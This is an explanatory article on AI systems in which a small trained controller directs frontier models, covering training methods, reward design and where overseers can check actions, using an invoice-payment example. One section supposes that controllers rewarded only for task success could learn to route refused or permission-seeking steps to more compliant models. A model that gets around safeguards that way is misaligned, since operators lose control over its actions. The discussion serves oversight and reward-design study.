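# Overseeing AI systems in which a small controller directs a much larger model

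## What a small controller and a large predictive model are

In some AI systems, a small component called the controller is in charge of a task and calls a much more capable model for whatever it cannot do alone. The controller may be a few lines of code, a routing layer that picks a model for each request, or a compact language model. Its output determines what goes to the larger model, when, and what happens with the answer. The large model supplies most of the knowledge and reasoning, and is usually a frontier language model, one of the most capable available at the time. The controller, the large model, the tools either can use, and the program that connects everything form a composed system. It is an open question whether oversight of such systems should focus on where the capability is, where decision authority is (the power to settle which action the system takes), or where software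 carries out the action.

The controller can be much smaller than the model it directs. Engineers measure size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained a controller with 8 billion parameters to call OpenAI's far larger GPT-5 as a tool. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an early form of this split for a car-racing game. Their controller had 867 parameters and steered with the help of networks that had nearly five million. Those networks formed a world model, which predicts what an environment will do next, given an action.

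### From predicting text to answering requests

Language models begin as predictors too. Developers give a network the opening of a document, such as a news article or a piece of code, and adjust its parameters until it assigns a high probability to the token (a word or fragment of a word) that comes next. To produce a longer text, the network predicts one token, adds it to the end and predicts again.

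Training a network only to predict text can give it general abilities, because predicting well can require them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then starts on a worked solution. A network can continue it correctly only if it has learned some procedure for multiplying. Similarly, making good predictions across many different chess games requires knowing the rules of chess. This first stage of training, called pre-training, produces a base model. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts.

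A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers can get it to act as a rough assistant by formatting the prompt as a conversation in which a helpful reply is the most likely continuation. Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt that opened with fourteen sample conversations. Post-training makes the assistant behavior lasting. Developers run the model on conversations and adjust its parameters to make accurate and helpful answers more probable and harmful ones less so. They also reward correct results in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and train models to write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

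Researchers disagree about how much a model is still a text predictor after post-training. Marks and colleagues argue that it still predicts text, and that post-training has mainly refined its representation of one character, the assistant, whose lines it predicts. They are unsure how complete that account is.

### Tool calls, scaffolds and the agent loop

A language model produces text. To affect anything outside the conversation, it needs tools, which are operations that other software performs, such as a web search or a bank transfer. The model requests one by writing a tool call, which names the tool and gives the details in a structured format. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code reads the request, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

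The scaffold is the program that builds the model's prompts, stores its memory, carries out its tool calls and starts the next round. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives this meaning and a looser one, in which a scaffold is any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. The narrower meaning is more useful here because the looser one would include the controller. In the narrower sense, the scaffold carries messages and the controller decides what they contain. When the controller is only a few lines of code, it may be in the same file as the scaffold, as the lines that choose between courses of action. AISafety.info also counts it as a practical advantage that people can read the text and code passing through a scaffold, while most of the reasoning inside a network takes the form of large arrays of numbers that researchers struggle to interpret.

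The agent loop is a repeated cycle of prompt, answer, action and observation that turns a model that writes text into an agent that completes tasks. Anthropic's *agent loop* documentation gives the example of a user who wants failing software tests fixed. On the first turn, the model calls a tool that runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it writes a short report to the user without calling a tool, which ends the loop.

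In that cycle, a developer can place code between the request for an action and the action itself. The code inspects each tool call and allows, alters or blocks it. When it blocks a call, the model receives a rejection instead of a result, and typically tries another way or reports that it cannot continue.

### The invoice desk

In the software example, a single model interprets the task, picks each step and writes the repair. In another example, a firm that pays a few hundred suppliers has split the work.

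A controller of 8 billion parameters runs on a firm's own computers. It can look up purchase orders and past invoices, send text to a frontier model hosted by an outside company, and use a payment tool to send money from the firm's account. When an invoice for €4,800 arrives from a paper supplier, the scaffold gives it to the controller along with the firm's payment rules. The controller fetches the purchase order and the supplier's last three invoices, sends everything to the large model, and asks whether the new invoice is in order. The large model replies that the amount matches the order but the bank account differs from the one on the earlier invoices, which is a common sign of fraud, and that someone should phone the supplier before the firm pays. The controller then either calls the payment tool or puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk, and the scaffold gives it the next invoice.

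The large model alone detected the changed account, but it could not move any money itself. In this advice arrangement, the large model only returns text, and the controller takes all the actions. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* is a commercial example, in which a cheaper model runs the task and a stronger model with no tools advises it.

The firm could instead have used a delegation arrangement, in which the controller chooses a large model, tells it to settle the invoice under the firm's rules and gives it the payment tool. The large model then runs its own agent loop, in which it fetches the order, compares the accounts and makes the payment call. The controller may receive only a closing report. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (Tang, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that direct a team of frontier models in a similar way, and Sakana AI's product announcement, *Sakana Fugu*,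 describes the directing model as small.

The two arrangements can differ in software by only one line of configuration, which lists the models that may use the payment tool. A firm can also combine them, taking advice on payments while delegating the task of writing to suppliers about late deliveries.

Both are the reverse of what developers more often build. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) says that its design "inverts a common sub-agent pattern", in which a larger model breaks up the work and hands the pieces to smaller ones. At the invoice desk, the frontier model in the common pattern would go through the morning's post, send each invoice to a small model to copy the figures into a form, and choose which invoices to pay. The small models could still misread a figure, but the strongest model would be in charge, so anyone testing it would be testing the part that makes the decisions.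 The reverse design is attractive because it saves money by running the expensive model only when the controller calls it.

### Formal and effective authority

Under the advice arrangement, the controller has formal authority over payments because the design gives it the payment tool. Whether it also has effective authority depends on which system's output, if changed, would change the action.

The firm could test which part determines a payment. It could replace the large model's warning about the paper supplier's invoice with a sentence saying all is in order, leave everything else unchanged, and run the controller again. If the controller held the invoice the first time and now pays it, the large model's text determined the outcome. The firm could also change the controller's question. If the controller had asked only whether the amount matched the order, the reply might not have mentioned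 the bank account, and the controller would then have paid. So both parts can have effective authority over a single payment, the large model through its answer and the controller through its question, and the balance may differ from one invoice to the next.

The distinction comes from the economics of organisations. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated the right to decide from what they called real authority, "the effective control over decisions". Their model has a principal, who holds the formal right, and an agent, who proposes projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns it with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one accepts the agent's proposal, because some of the projects are bad enough that a blind choice would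 be worse. The principal can therefore expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *B* is the profit from her best project, *α* is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the agent's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to become informed.

The middle term is the one that matters for the invoice desk. The subordinate's proposal goes through with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the superior has the formal right to decide. Suppose the controller can judge one difficult invoice in ten by itself and the large model can judge nine in ten. Then the large model's advice settles 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the difficult invoices, while the controller holds the payment tool for all of them. The firm's loss depends on *α*, and is small if the advice nearly always serves the firm's interests. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates,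 because a busy superior has no time to look into each proposal. A tight cap on a controller's turns or spending could have a similar effect.

The analogy is imperfect because the principal in the economic model knows when she is uninformed, whereas a small language model can be wrong without any sign of it and may be as likely to overrule good advice as to accept bad advice. The principal can also learn more by trying harder, while a controller may have reached the limit of what 8 billion parameters can do. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), which applies this literature to AI, notes that organisation theorists have long accepted that the unit with the information need not be the one that decides, but that most of them wrote before one of the units could be an AI model.

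Still, there is a realistic risk that the controller will simply approve whatever the larger model says. When Su and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model a choice of four models to call and no special training, it passed hard exam questions to GPT-5 in 73 per cent of cases, despite an instruction to keep costs down. Passing on a question doesn't mean adopting the answer, but a controller that cannot answer the question itself has little basis for rejecting the reply.

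### Where an overseer could look

Testing a single-model agent shows a developer both what the agent can do and what it tends to choose. At the invoice desk, testing each model separately doesn't show this for the combined system that pays the invoices. Tested alone, the controller looks like a modest model that overlooks changed bank accounts, and the large model looks like a well-informed adviser with no access to money.

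Testing the whole system helps, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Overseers therefore also read what they can of a model's internal workings and its written reasoning. They use monitors, which may be people, programs or other models, to watch a system as it runs and flag or stop some of what it does. All of this takes staff time and computing power, so work on one part leaves less time for the others. The firm can inspect the controller on its own computers, but the company that hosts the large model may send the firm only text.

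An overseer could look for the changed bank account in three places. At the controller, the overseer would check whether it asks about accounts at all and whether it acts on a warning. At the large model, the overseer would check whether it notices the change and reports it accurately, and perhaps what else a model that knows so much about fraud could do if other people used it. At the point of action, a short program could compare the account in each payment call with the firm's own register of suppliers, without reading any text that either model wrote. Under the delegation arrangement, the register check stays the same, but the large model makes the payment call. An overseer who watches only the controller may then first learn of the new account from the closing report, after the money has been sent.

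## How small controllers are built and trained

The controller at the invoice desk is a compact language model, but simpler components can do the same job. A developer can write the controller as a fixed loop, prompt an existing small model, attach a small scoring layer to one, or train one to write plans and tool calls. An overseer can read a fixed loop line by line. Because a trained controller's behavior isn't written out in code, the overseer needs to know what its training rewarded.

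### Fixed loops and prompted models

In a fixed loop, a programmer decides in advance which model gets each question and what happens to the answer. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) compares its own trained controller with two such loops. One prompts a model up to five times to revise its answer, showing it all its earlier attempts. The other, called Mixture-of-Agents, sends the question to seven models and then passes all seven answers to a randomly chosen model, which writes the final answer.

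The code has formal authority over every step of such a loop, but the last model in the chain decides the answer. On one reading-comprehension question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right option, but the final model rejected it after reading mistaken reasoning from weaker models. An overseer who had read the code would have known which model saw which answers, but could not have predicted the result. At the invoice desk, a loop might send every invoice to the large model with the same question and pay unless the reply contains the word "hold". The large model would then have effective authority over every payment, and the overseer would learn little from studying the loop about which invoices the firm pays.

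A developer can replace the fixed choices with a small language model by describing the available models and tools in its prompt. This takes no training, but the system inherits the model's existing biases. The untrained small model that Su and colleagues tested relied heavily on GPT-5. When they used GPT-5 as a stronger controller, it chose itself or its smaller relative, GPT-5-mini, 98 per cent of the time.

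Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same instructions as their trained controller, and let them retry whenever they produced a malformed plan. Both misjudged which models were good at which tasks. GPT-5 sometimes made a weak open model the final checker, and that model often broke the solution's required format. Neither controller could learn from these failures, as a controller in training can, because its prompt and parameters stayed the same from one question to the next.

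### Routing heads

A language model converts each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that represents the token in context. The model normally uses the hidden state to score every token that could come next. A routing head is a small extra layer that uses the hidden state to score the available large models instead.

*Trinity* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) attached such a head to a language model of about 0.6 billion parameters. The hidden state *h* has 1,024 numbers, and the head is a table of weights *W* with ten rows of 1,024, or 10,240 weights. Multiplying the two, *z* = *Wh*, gives ten scores, one for each of the seven models in the pool and one for each of the three roles the chosen model can play. A thinker plans, a worker solves and a verifier checks. The scaffold adds a standard prompt for the chosen role, sends the chosen model the whole conversation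 so far, and appends its reply. It repeats this for up to five turns, stopping early if a verifier accepts the solution.

The program discards any text that the small model writes. Xu and colleagues trained the head and fewer than 10,000 parameters inside the small model, for a total of under 20,000. A head this small can work because the hidden states already separate the questions by kind of task. A linear classifier given only those states sorted the questions into four kinds without error.

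Fugu, the faster of the two systems that Tang and colleagues describe, simplifies this design. It has no roles, so the head's only output is one score per large model. Because the program reads the hidden state at an early position in the text, the small model never has to write a reply and the request goes straight to the chosen model.

Fugu's training has two stages. In the first, the developers run every large model in the pool several times on each training question and average its scores. They turn these averages into a target probability for each model *j*:

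*p*(*j*) = exp(*r*(*j*)/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*r*(*k*)/*τ*),

where *r*(*j*) is the model's average score, the sum runs over all the models, and the temperature *τ* sets how strongly the target favours the best one. Suppose three models each answer a question ten times, and are right nine times, eight times and once. With a temperature of 0.2, the target probabilities are 62, 37 and 1 per cent. A single label for the best model would have taught the head that the second model was as bad a choice as the third.

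Training then adjusts the head, and a few numbers inside the small model, to bring its own probabilities *π*(*j*) closer to the target. It does this by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

*D*(*p* ‖ *π*) = Σⱼ *p*(*j*) log(*p*(*j*)/*π*(*j*)),

averaged over all the questions. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

The first stage treats each question as a single choice, but a real task can take many turns. For the second stage, the developers collected sessions from coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, and built tasks that involve editing files, calling tools and reading error messages. The head picks a large model at every turn, and the run earns 1 if the task is complete at the end and 0 otherwise. Tang and colleagues found that these sessions showed differences between models that ordinary test scores had hidden. For example, some models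 plan well but use tools unreliably.

When a long run ends in a single success or failure, it is hard to tell which of thousands of parameters helped. Xu and colleagues tried a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the effect of each parameter, but the head still chose among the models almost at random. Supervised labels would have required too many calls. Labelling the best model for a single turn took 147,000 calls, and they estimated that five turns with a choice of roles would take more than 85 billion.

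Both systems therefore use an evolutionary method. The program starts from the current parameters *θ* and makes a set of candidates,

*θ*(*k*) = *θ* + *σDz*(*k*),

where *z*(*k*) is random noise, *D* sets how far each parameter varies and *σ* is the overall step size. It runs every candidate on whole tasks, and a weighted average of the most successful ones becomes the next *θ*. Trinity's version makes 32 candidates and runs each 16 times, so one round of evolution takes 512 complete runs.

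A routing head only chooses which large model to use. It writes no text, so it cannot influence that model by asking a leading question or leaving out a warning. How much its choice matters depends on what the chosen model can do. In Trinity, the chosen model only returned text, and Xu and colleagues list as a limitation that their system could make plans involving tools but not carry them out. In Fugu's coding sessions, a very similar head chooses a model that edits files and runs commands. The only record the head leaves is a set of scores, which does not include reasons for its choice.

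### Controllers that write plans

The Conductor, a trained controller built by Nielsen and colleagues, is a language model with 7 billion parameters. It chooses large models and also writes their instructions. It reads a question, reasons in writing, and then produces a plan of up to five steps. Each step has a subtask in ordinary language, the number identifying the model that will do it, and an access list of the earlier steps that model will see.

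One example is a programming problem about counting the stretches of a list that contain every distinct value in the list. The Conductor's plan has two steps. Model 2 develops an efficient method, with an empty access list. Model 0 then writes the method as a Python program, with access to everything before it. The scaffold runs the steps in order and returns the last output as the answer. The Conductor receives only a number for each model, so it cannot rely on information about the better-known ones from its training data.

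An access list can matter as much as an instruction. Suppose a plan for the invoice desk has one model compare bank accounts and a second prepare the payment. Both subtasks look sensible on their own, but if the second step has an empty access list, the second model never receives the first model's warning that the account has changed.

The reward for a plan is 0 if the scaffold cannot read the three lists, 0.5 if it can read them but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The 0.5 reward encourages usable plans before the model can produce good ones. Other developers deal with the same problem by first training the controller on examples. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports that without this training, a model rarely writes calls that run, so nearly every attempt fails, and reinforcement learning can then push the controller towards avoiding its tools and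 answering everything itself.

To turn rewards into training, the Conductor writes 64 plans for each question, and the program compares them with one another. This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Each plan gets an advantage,

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

where *r* is its reward and the mean and standard deviation come from the whole group. Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four plans earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all of them earn 1, no plan differs from the mean and training has no reason to prefer any of them. A plan that reached the right answer through instructions the user would have objected to then counts the same as the rest.

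This training takes little compute. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on 960 problems for 200 rounds, using two graphics processors. By the end, it wrote plans with separate planning and checking steps that nobody had prescribed. Its plans averaged about three steps, with more for hard programming problems than for factual questions, although the reward did not penalize extra steps.

Unexpectedly, the Conductor did better when the sample plans in its prompt came from other kinds of task than when they came from the kind it was training on. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that samples from the same kind of task let it earn reward by repeating a strategy they provided, while samples from other kinds forced it to explore.

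Fugu-Ultra, the slower and more capable system from Tang and colleagues, uses the same five-step plans and the same three rewards, but any of its large models can call tools in the user's environment, which makes it a delegation arrangement. In training, they could do so without limit. The scaffold must record which model made each call so that it can return the result to that model. Within a plan, a model sees what another has done only if the access list allows it, because otherwise the others all tend to follow the first model to act. Every model can see the tool calls from earlier plans in the same conversation, so it doesn't need to repeat them.

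### ToolOrchestra's loop and reward

The Conductor commits to a plan before any large model answers. The controller in ToolOrchestra, which Su and colleagues trained from the open model Qwen3-8B, instead chooses one call at a time, in an agent loop of up to 50 turns. In each turn it writes out its reasoning, then names a tool and its inputs.

The controller receives web search, a code interpreter and GPT-5 each as a name, a description and a list of inputs. A language model wrote each large model's description based on how that model had done on ten sample tasks. During training, Su and colleagues varied which tools were available and what they cost so that the controller would not depend on a fixed set.

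The reward begins with a list of measurements, *M*, for each run. The list contains the number of calls to each tool, the outcome (1 if the run solved the task, 0 if not), the cost and the time taken. Cost and time enter as negative numbers, so that a higher value is always better. The program then rescales each measurement across a batch of runs:

(value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The lowest value in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A measurement that is the same in every run counts as 0. A second list, *P*, holds the user's preferences, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each measurement. The reward is

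*R* = *P* · *M* if the run solved the task, and *R* = 0 if it did not,

where the dot means multiplying each rescaled measurement by its weight and adding up the results.

Suppose the firm runs one large model on its own computers and can also call a hosted one. It wants to keep its invoices in-house, so it weights calls to the in-house model at 1 and calls to the hosted one at 0. It weights the outcome at 1, cost at 0.5 and time at 0. The controller attempts the same invoice four times.

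| Run | In-house calls | Hosted calls | Solved | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | yes | 2 cents | 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | yes | 10 cents | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | yes | 6 cents | 0 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| D | 2 | 0 | no | 4 cents | 0 |

ToolOrchestra also trains with GRPO, which compares each run's reward with the group's average, about 1.44 here. Run B scores above that average, so training makes it more likely, even though the invoice left the firm twice. It scores below run A only because its hosted calls were expensive. In run D the invoice stayed inside the firm, but the run gets the lowest reward because it failed.

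The weights cannot go below zero, and a weight of zero gives no credit but imposes no penalty, so a user can favor some tools but cannot ban others. Su and colleagues give the example of an employee with confidential information on a company server who wants to avoid outside services as much as possible. The matching weights are 1 for local search and for two open models that the company can host, and 0 for everything else, including web search, two OpenAI models and cost. Under those weights, two successful runs that used the local tools equally often would earn the same reward, even if one also sent the confidential material to OpenAI.

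### Small advisers that steer a large model

A small trained model can also influence a large one without choosing it or having access to any tools. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models, such as a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, to write advice for a large model whose parameters the researchers could not change. The scaffold puts the advice into the large model's prompt, and the large model does the task. This reverses the roles in the advice arrangement, where the large model advises and the small one does the task.

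In the simplest version, the adviser gives its advice before the large model starts. In another, the large model makes a first attempt, the adviser comments on it, and the large model revises. Asawa and colleagues found that this second version worked better on complex tasks, and they expected it to limit the damage from bad advice. On long software tasks, the adviser added new advice every five steps.

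The adviser's reward depends on the large model's final output. For tax calculations the reward is 1 or 0, and for translation it measures similarity to a reference text. For software it rewards both correctness and taking fewer steps, and the results show why both were necessary. Without an adviser, the large model solved 61.2 per cent of the software tasks in 19.1 steps on average. An untrained adviser told to promote efficiency cut this to 13.7 steps, but the share of tasks solved fell to 52.6 per cent. With a trained adviser, the large model again solved 61.2 per cent, in 14.4 steps on average.

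Advisers can also learn things nobody has written down. In one test, the system wrote reviews for named users, each of whom had a preference that the prompts never mentioned. The advisers learned such preferences from the scores alone and passed them on as advice. An overseer could have found those preferences in the advice, but not in the developers' instructions.

Asawa and colleagues trained their advisers with cheap large models and then attached them to frontier ones, because they estimated that training with a frontier model could take 32,000 calls for one task. An adviser trained with GPT-4.1 mini still raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the tax task from 67.2 to 85.6 per cent. Developers can therefore change a composed system's capability by replacing only the large model, and safety tests run with the cheaper model may no longer apply.

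### What the rewards leave out

Later controllers have similar rewards. In *MAESTRO*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter controller with 1 point for a right answer and a 1-point deduction for a malformed run. In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) included cost in the reward. With their settings, a run with a right answer earns between 0.9 and 1, depending on its price, and a run with a wrong answer earns at most 0.1, for a well-formed plan. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) scores each decision on whether the scaffold can execute it, how well the work that follows from it succeeds, and what that work costs. Even *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026), which presents a model as safe by design, bases its controller's reward on task outcome and system efficiency.

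These rewards score success, cost, correct form and, in ToolOrchestra, the user's preferences. They contain no term for harm or for exceeding a permission, though some harmful actions lower the reward indirectly. In ToolOrchestra's simulated business tasks, a run counts as solved only if it leaves the database in the same state as the correct sequence of actions would. A run that paid the wrong account would fail that check. A run that made a forbidden look-up or sent a message disclosing a supplier's bank details could still pass, because neither action would change the database.

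Leaving a penalty for harm out of the reward made sense for the early experiments, since it would almost never apply to a mathematics question. Xu and colleagues saw no ethical concerns in work that only improved scores on established tests, and Nielsen and colleagues foresaw no particular problems with privacy or security. The omission matters more in Fugu-Ultra, a commercial product that uses the Conductor's reward unchanged with large models that can call tools.

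Rewarding a controller for task success may also teach it to avoid the large models' caution. If a large model refuses a step or stops to ask for permission, the task can fail, just as it can after a mistake. A controller trained on such cases could learn to send those steps to a model that will carry them out. This is an inference from how the rewards are defined, not an observed result.

ToolOrchestra's test of preferences is the closest thing to a test of obedience. Su and colleagues took preference instructions that they had kept out of training and added one to each test question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, their controller scored 46.7 for following preferences. In the same role, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40.2, GPT-5 34.6 and the untrained Qwen3-8B 25.3. On the two other benchmarks, the trained controller led Claude Opus 4.1, again the runner-up,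 by 5 and 6 points.

To calculate these scores, the program divides the number of calls to each tool on each question by the number that the untrained model made, treats the outcome, cost and time in a similar way, and applies the user's weights. A run that fails the task scores 0. A controller can therefore score higher by solving more questions, without following preferences any better, and a call to a tool that the user wanted to avoid carries no direct penalty. This means the scores do not show what share of instructions a controller obeyed. A stricter test would forbid a tool outright, count the calls to it, and include some tasks that the controller cannot complete without breaking the rule.

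Researchers have put safety into the rewards of other tool-using agents. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compares whole runs, including the reasoning and tool calls, so a run can lose points for an unsafe step even when its final answer looks acceptable. A run scores 0 to 3 for safety and up to 2 more for correct format, and it loses points for excessive length. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) divides tools into standard and risky ones, and its reward discourages an agent from using a risky tool too early. Both papers train agents that use tools themselves, rather than small controllers that direct larger models.

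A developer could add either kind of term to a controller in the advice arrangement fairly easily, because the controller makes the risky calls itself. At the invoice desk, the payment tool would count as risky, and the judge would see every use of it. Delegation is harder because the payment call is in the large model's record, not the controller's. The training program would have to collect both records, and the developer would have to decide how much to penalise the controller for a payment the large model made.

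Even a well-designed penalty only makes an action less likely. For actions that must never happen, the firm can change the configuration, for example by removing the payment tool from the list a large model may use. Fugu's design similarly lets an operator exclude a large model or a provider from the pool without retraining the controller.

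## How much of the system's capability comes from each part

An operator can measure how much a large model contributes by removing it from the controller's pool and seeing how much the system's score changes. The same method works for any part, as long as the operator swaps only that part and keeps the rest fixed. Su and colleagues did this with ToolOrchestra, changing the tools and the controller separately.

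### Swapping the tools, then the controller

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The basic tools are search and a code interpreter. In the last column, the controller could also call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and several open models. The scores date from late 2025 and newer systems have scored higher, but the design of the experiment is still useful.

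| Controller | No tools | Basic tools | Basic tools and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 4.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 3.6 | 6.8 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.8 | 4.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.2 | 14.0 | 32.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as a controller | not tested | not tested | 37.1 |

With basic tools, the untrained Qwen3-8B scores 4.7. Access to other models adds 25.9 points, and training Qwen3-8B as a controller adds another 6.5. Access therefore accounts for about 80 per cent of the total gain. Its share is 85 per cent on FRAMES, whose questions each require several Wikipedia articles, and 80 per cent on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service.

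The choice of controller still makes a large difference. In the last column, seven controllers with identical tools score from 19.7 to 37.1, and size does not explain the order. Llama-3.3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but scores 11 points lower. Across the three benchmarks, Llama-3.3-70B called another copy of itself 4.8 times per task and GPT-5 only 1.8 times, while the untrained Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 6.0 times. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score, cut its calls to GPT-5 to 1.6 per task, and reduced its average cost from 27.6 to 9.2 cents.

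In Su and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's score fell from 35.1 to 21.2 when it directed other models, which is lower than its score with no tools. They attribute this to its habit of delegating to GPT-5-mini, which it called 5.6 times per task, against 2.7 calls to GPT-5. That is probably only part of the explanation. When they tested every controller with a second pool that contained neither model, GPT-5 scored 16.4, although two other OpenAI models were still available to it. By contrast, in *Orchestra-o1* (2026), which tests agents on multimedia questions, GPT-5's score rose from 53.9 to 72.8 per cent when it moved from a simple agent loop to a framework for directing other agents, with the same tools. The information a controller has about the models it can call may matter here. When *SwarmBench* (2026) removed three kinds of information from controllers one at a time, scores fell most without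 the descriptions of what each model could do.

The second pool also shows how much the trained controller depends on the models it directs. The same controller scored 37.1 with the first pool and 22.0 with the second. Both scores were about 2 points above the best that Su and colleagues recorded for a single member of the pool using basic tools (35.1 for GPT-5 in the first, 19.8 for Claude Opus 4.1 in the second). Two pools are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a well-trained controller scores slightly higher with a pool than the pool's strongest member would alone.

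### Experiments in which the controller matters more

Some swap experiments instead suggest that the controller matters more than the models it directs. *PEAR* (2025) tests systems in which one model plans and another carries out the plan. A weak planner lowered scores far more than a weak executor did, and a strong executor could not make up for a weak planner. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a controller with 8 billion parameters directed helpers of different sizes on GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants. When the controller reasoned in writing, the system scored 23.0 with helpers of either 1.7 billion or 8 billion parameters, and 23.6 with helpers of 32 billion.

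The results probably differ because the experiments compared different ranges of models. Replacing a helper of 1.7 billion parameters with one of 32 billion may add little that the controller lacks, since neither is a frontier model. ToolOrchestra compared having GPT-5 with not having it. A swap measures a part's contribution relative to its replacement, so a result from one range is weak evidence about another.

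A planner's size is also a poor guide to its contribution. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026) varied only the planning model in a system that chooses software tools. A trained 8-billion-parameter planner did best, and the much larger Llama-4-Maverick did worse than the untrained version of that planner.

A separate planner may also become less useful as models improve. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner and an executor that both ran on the same model. Adding the planner raised the success rate from 74.8 to 78.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the difference almost disappeared with the stronger Opus 4.6.

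### Fugu-Ultra and the advisor strategy

In June 2026, Tang and colleagues compared Fugu-Ultra with three of the frontier models it directs: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. It outscored all three on seven of eleven tests. Its lead over the best of them was 4.7 points on LiveCodeBench, 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.9 on Terminal-Bench, all of which involve programming, but only 0.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 50.0. On the other four tests, it tied with two of the models on simulated banking conversations and scored between 0.2 and 1.2 points below the best model on scientific programming and on two tests with very long documents.

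These comparisons are less controlled than ToolOrchestra's. Tang and colleagues ran Fugu-Ultra themselves but took most of the other scores from the models' developers or public leaderboards. For LiveCodeBench, they fixed a fault in their testing software that had rejected some valid programs, but took the workers' scores from an outside site. Part of the largest gain could therefore come from the fix.

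Two smaller tests used the same set-up for every system. In one, agents ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra reached an average error of 0.9774 over three attempts, and the best single model reached 0.9781. This gap is smaller than the variation between attempts. In the other test, each system wrote a program to find the reading order of characters scattered across 25 pages of classical Japanese letters. Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1, compared with 0.642 for the program from the best single model.

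A controller can also make the system perform worse than the best model in its pool. The faster version of Fugu, which picks one model per turn, scored 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 69.2. Always choosing Opus would presumably have done better, although the two scores may come from different scaffolds.

The large model's contribution is easier to isolate when the small model asks it for advice. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and 41.2 per cent when it could ask Claude Opus 4.6 for advice. Opus typically writes only 400 to 700 tokens each time, so a few short plans or corrections more than doubled the score.

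The larger Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 points on a programming test with the same adviser, while the cost per task fell by 11.9 per cent. However, the runs with the adviser also turned off the written reasoning that Sonnet used when working alone and gave it an extra set of instructions. The Haiku runs did not have these differences, so they are better evidence of the adviser's effect. Anthropic recommends that developers use their own tasks to test the small model alone, the small model with advice, and the large model alone.

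### Dividing the credit

One of Fugu-Ultra's programming tasks shows why credit is hard to divide. The controller first asked Opus to investigate an error that appeared when a user added a login device. Opus traced the problem through the server's code but didn't find the cause. The controller then asked GPT to start over, and GPT found the cause in the user's software. Opus used that finding to write the fix. Removing either model, or the decision to switch between them, might have left the error in place, so measuring each part's contribution by removing it could give every part full credit for the same success.

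The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids counting the credit more than once. It adds the parts one at a time in every possible order, records how much the score rises when each part arrives, and averages. For ToolOrchestra, let *L* be access to large models and *T* be the controller's training, and let *v* be the score with a given set of parts. The credit for access is

*φ*(*L*) = ½[*v*(*L*) − *v*(neither)] + ½[*v*(*L* and *T*) − *v*(*T*)].

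The table gives three of the four scores: 4.7 with neither access nor training, 30.6 with access alone and 37.1 with both. It lacks *v*(*T*), the score of the trained controller with only basic tools, which one more run of the benchmark would provide. Without that score, the formula gives 31.5 − *v*(*T*)/2 for access and 0.9 + *v*(*T*)/2 for training. If *v*(*T*) were 5, access would get 29.0 of the 32.4 points gained and training 3.4. If it were 15, access would get 24.0 and training 8.4.

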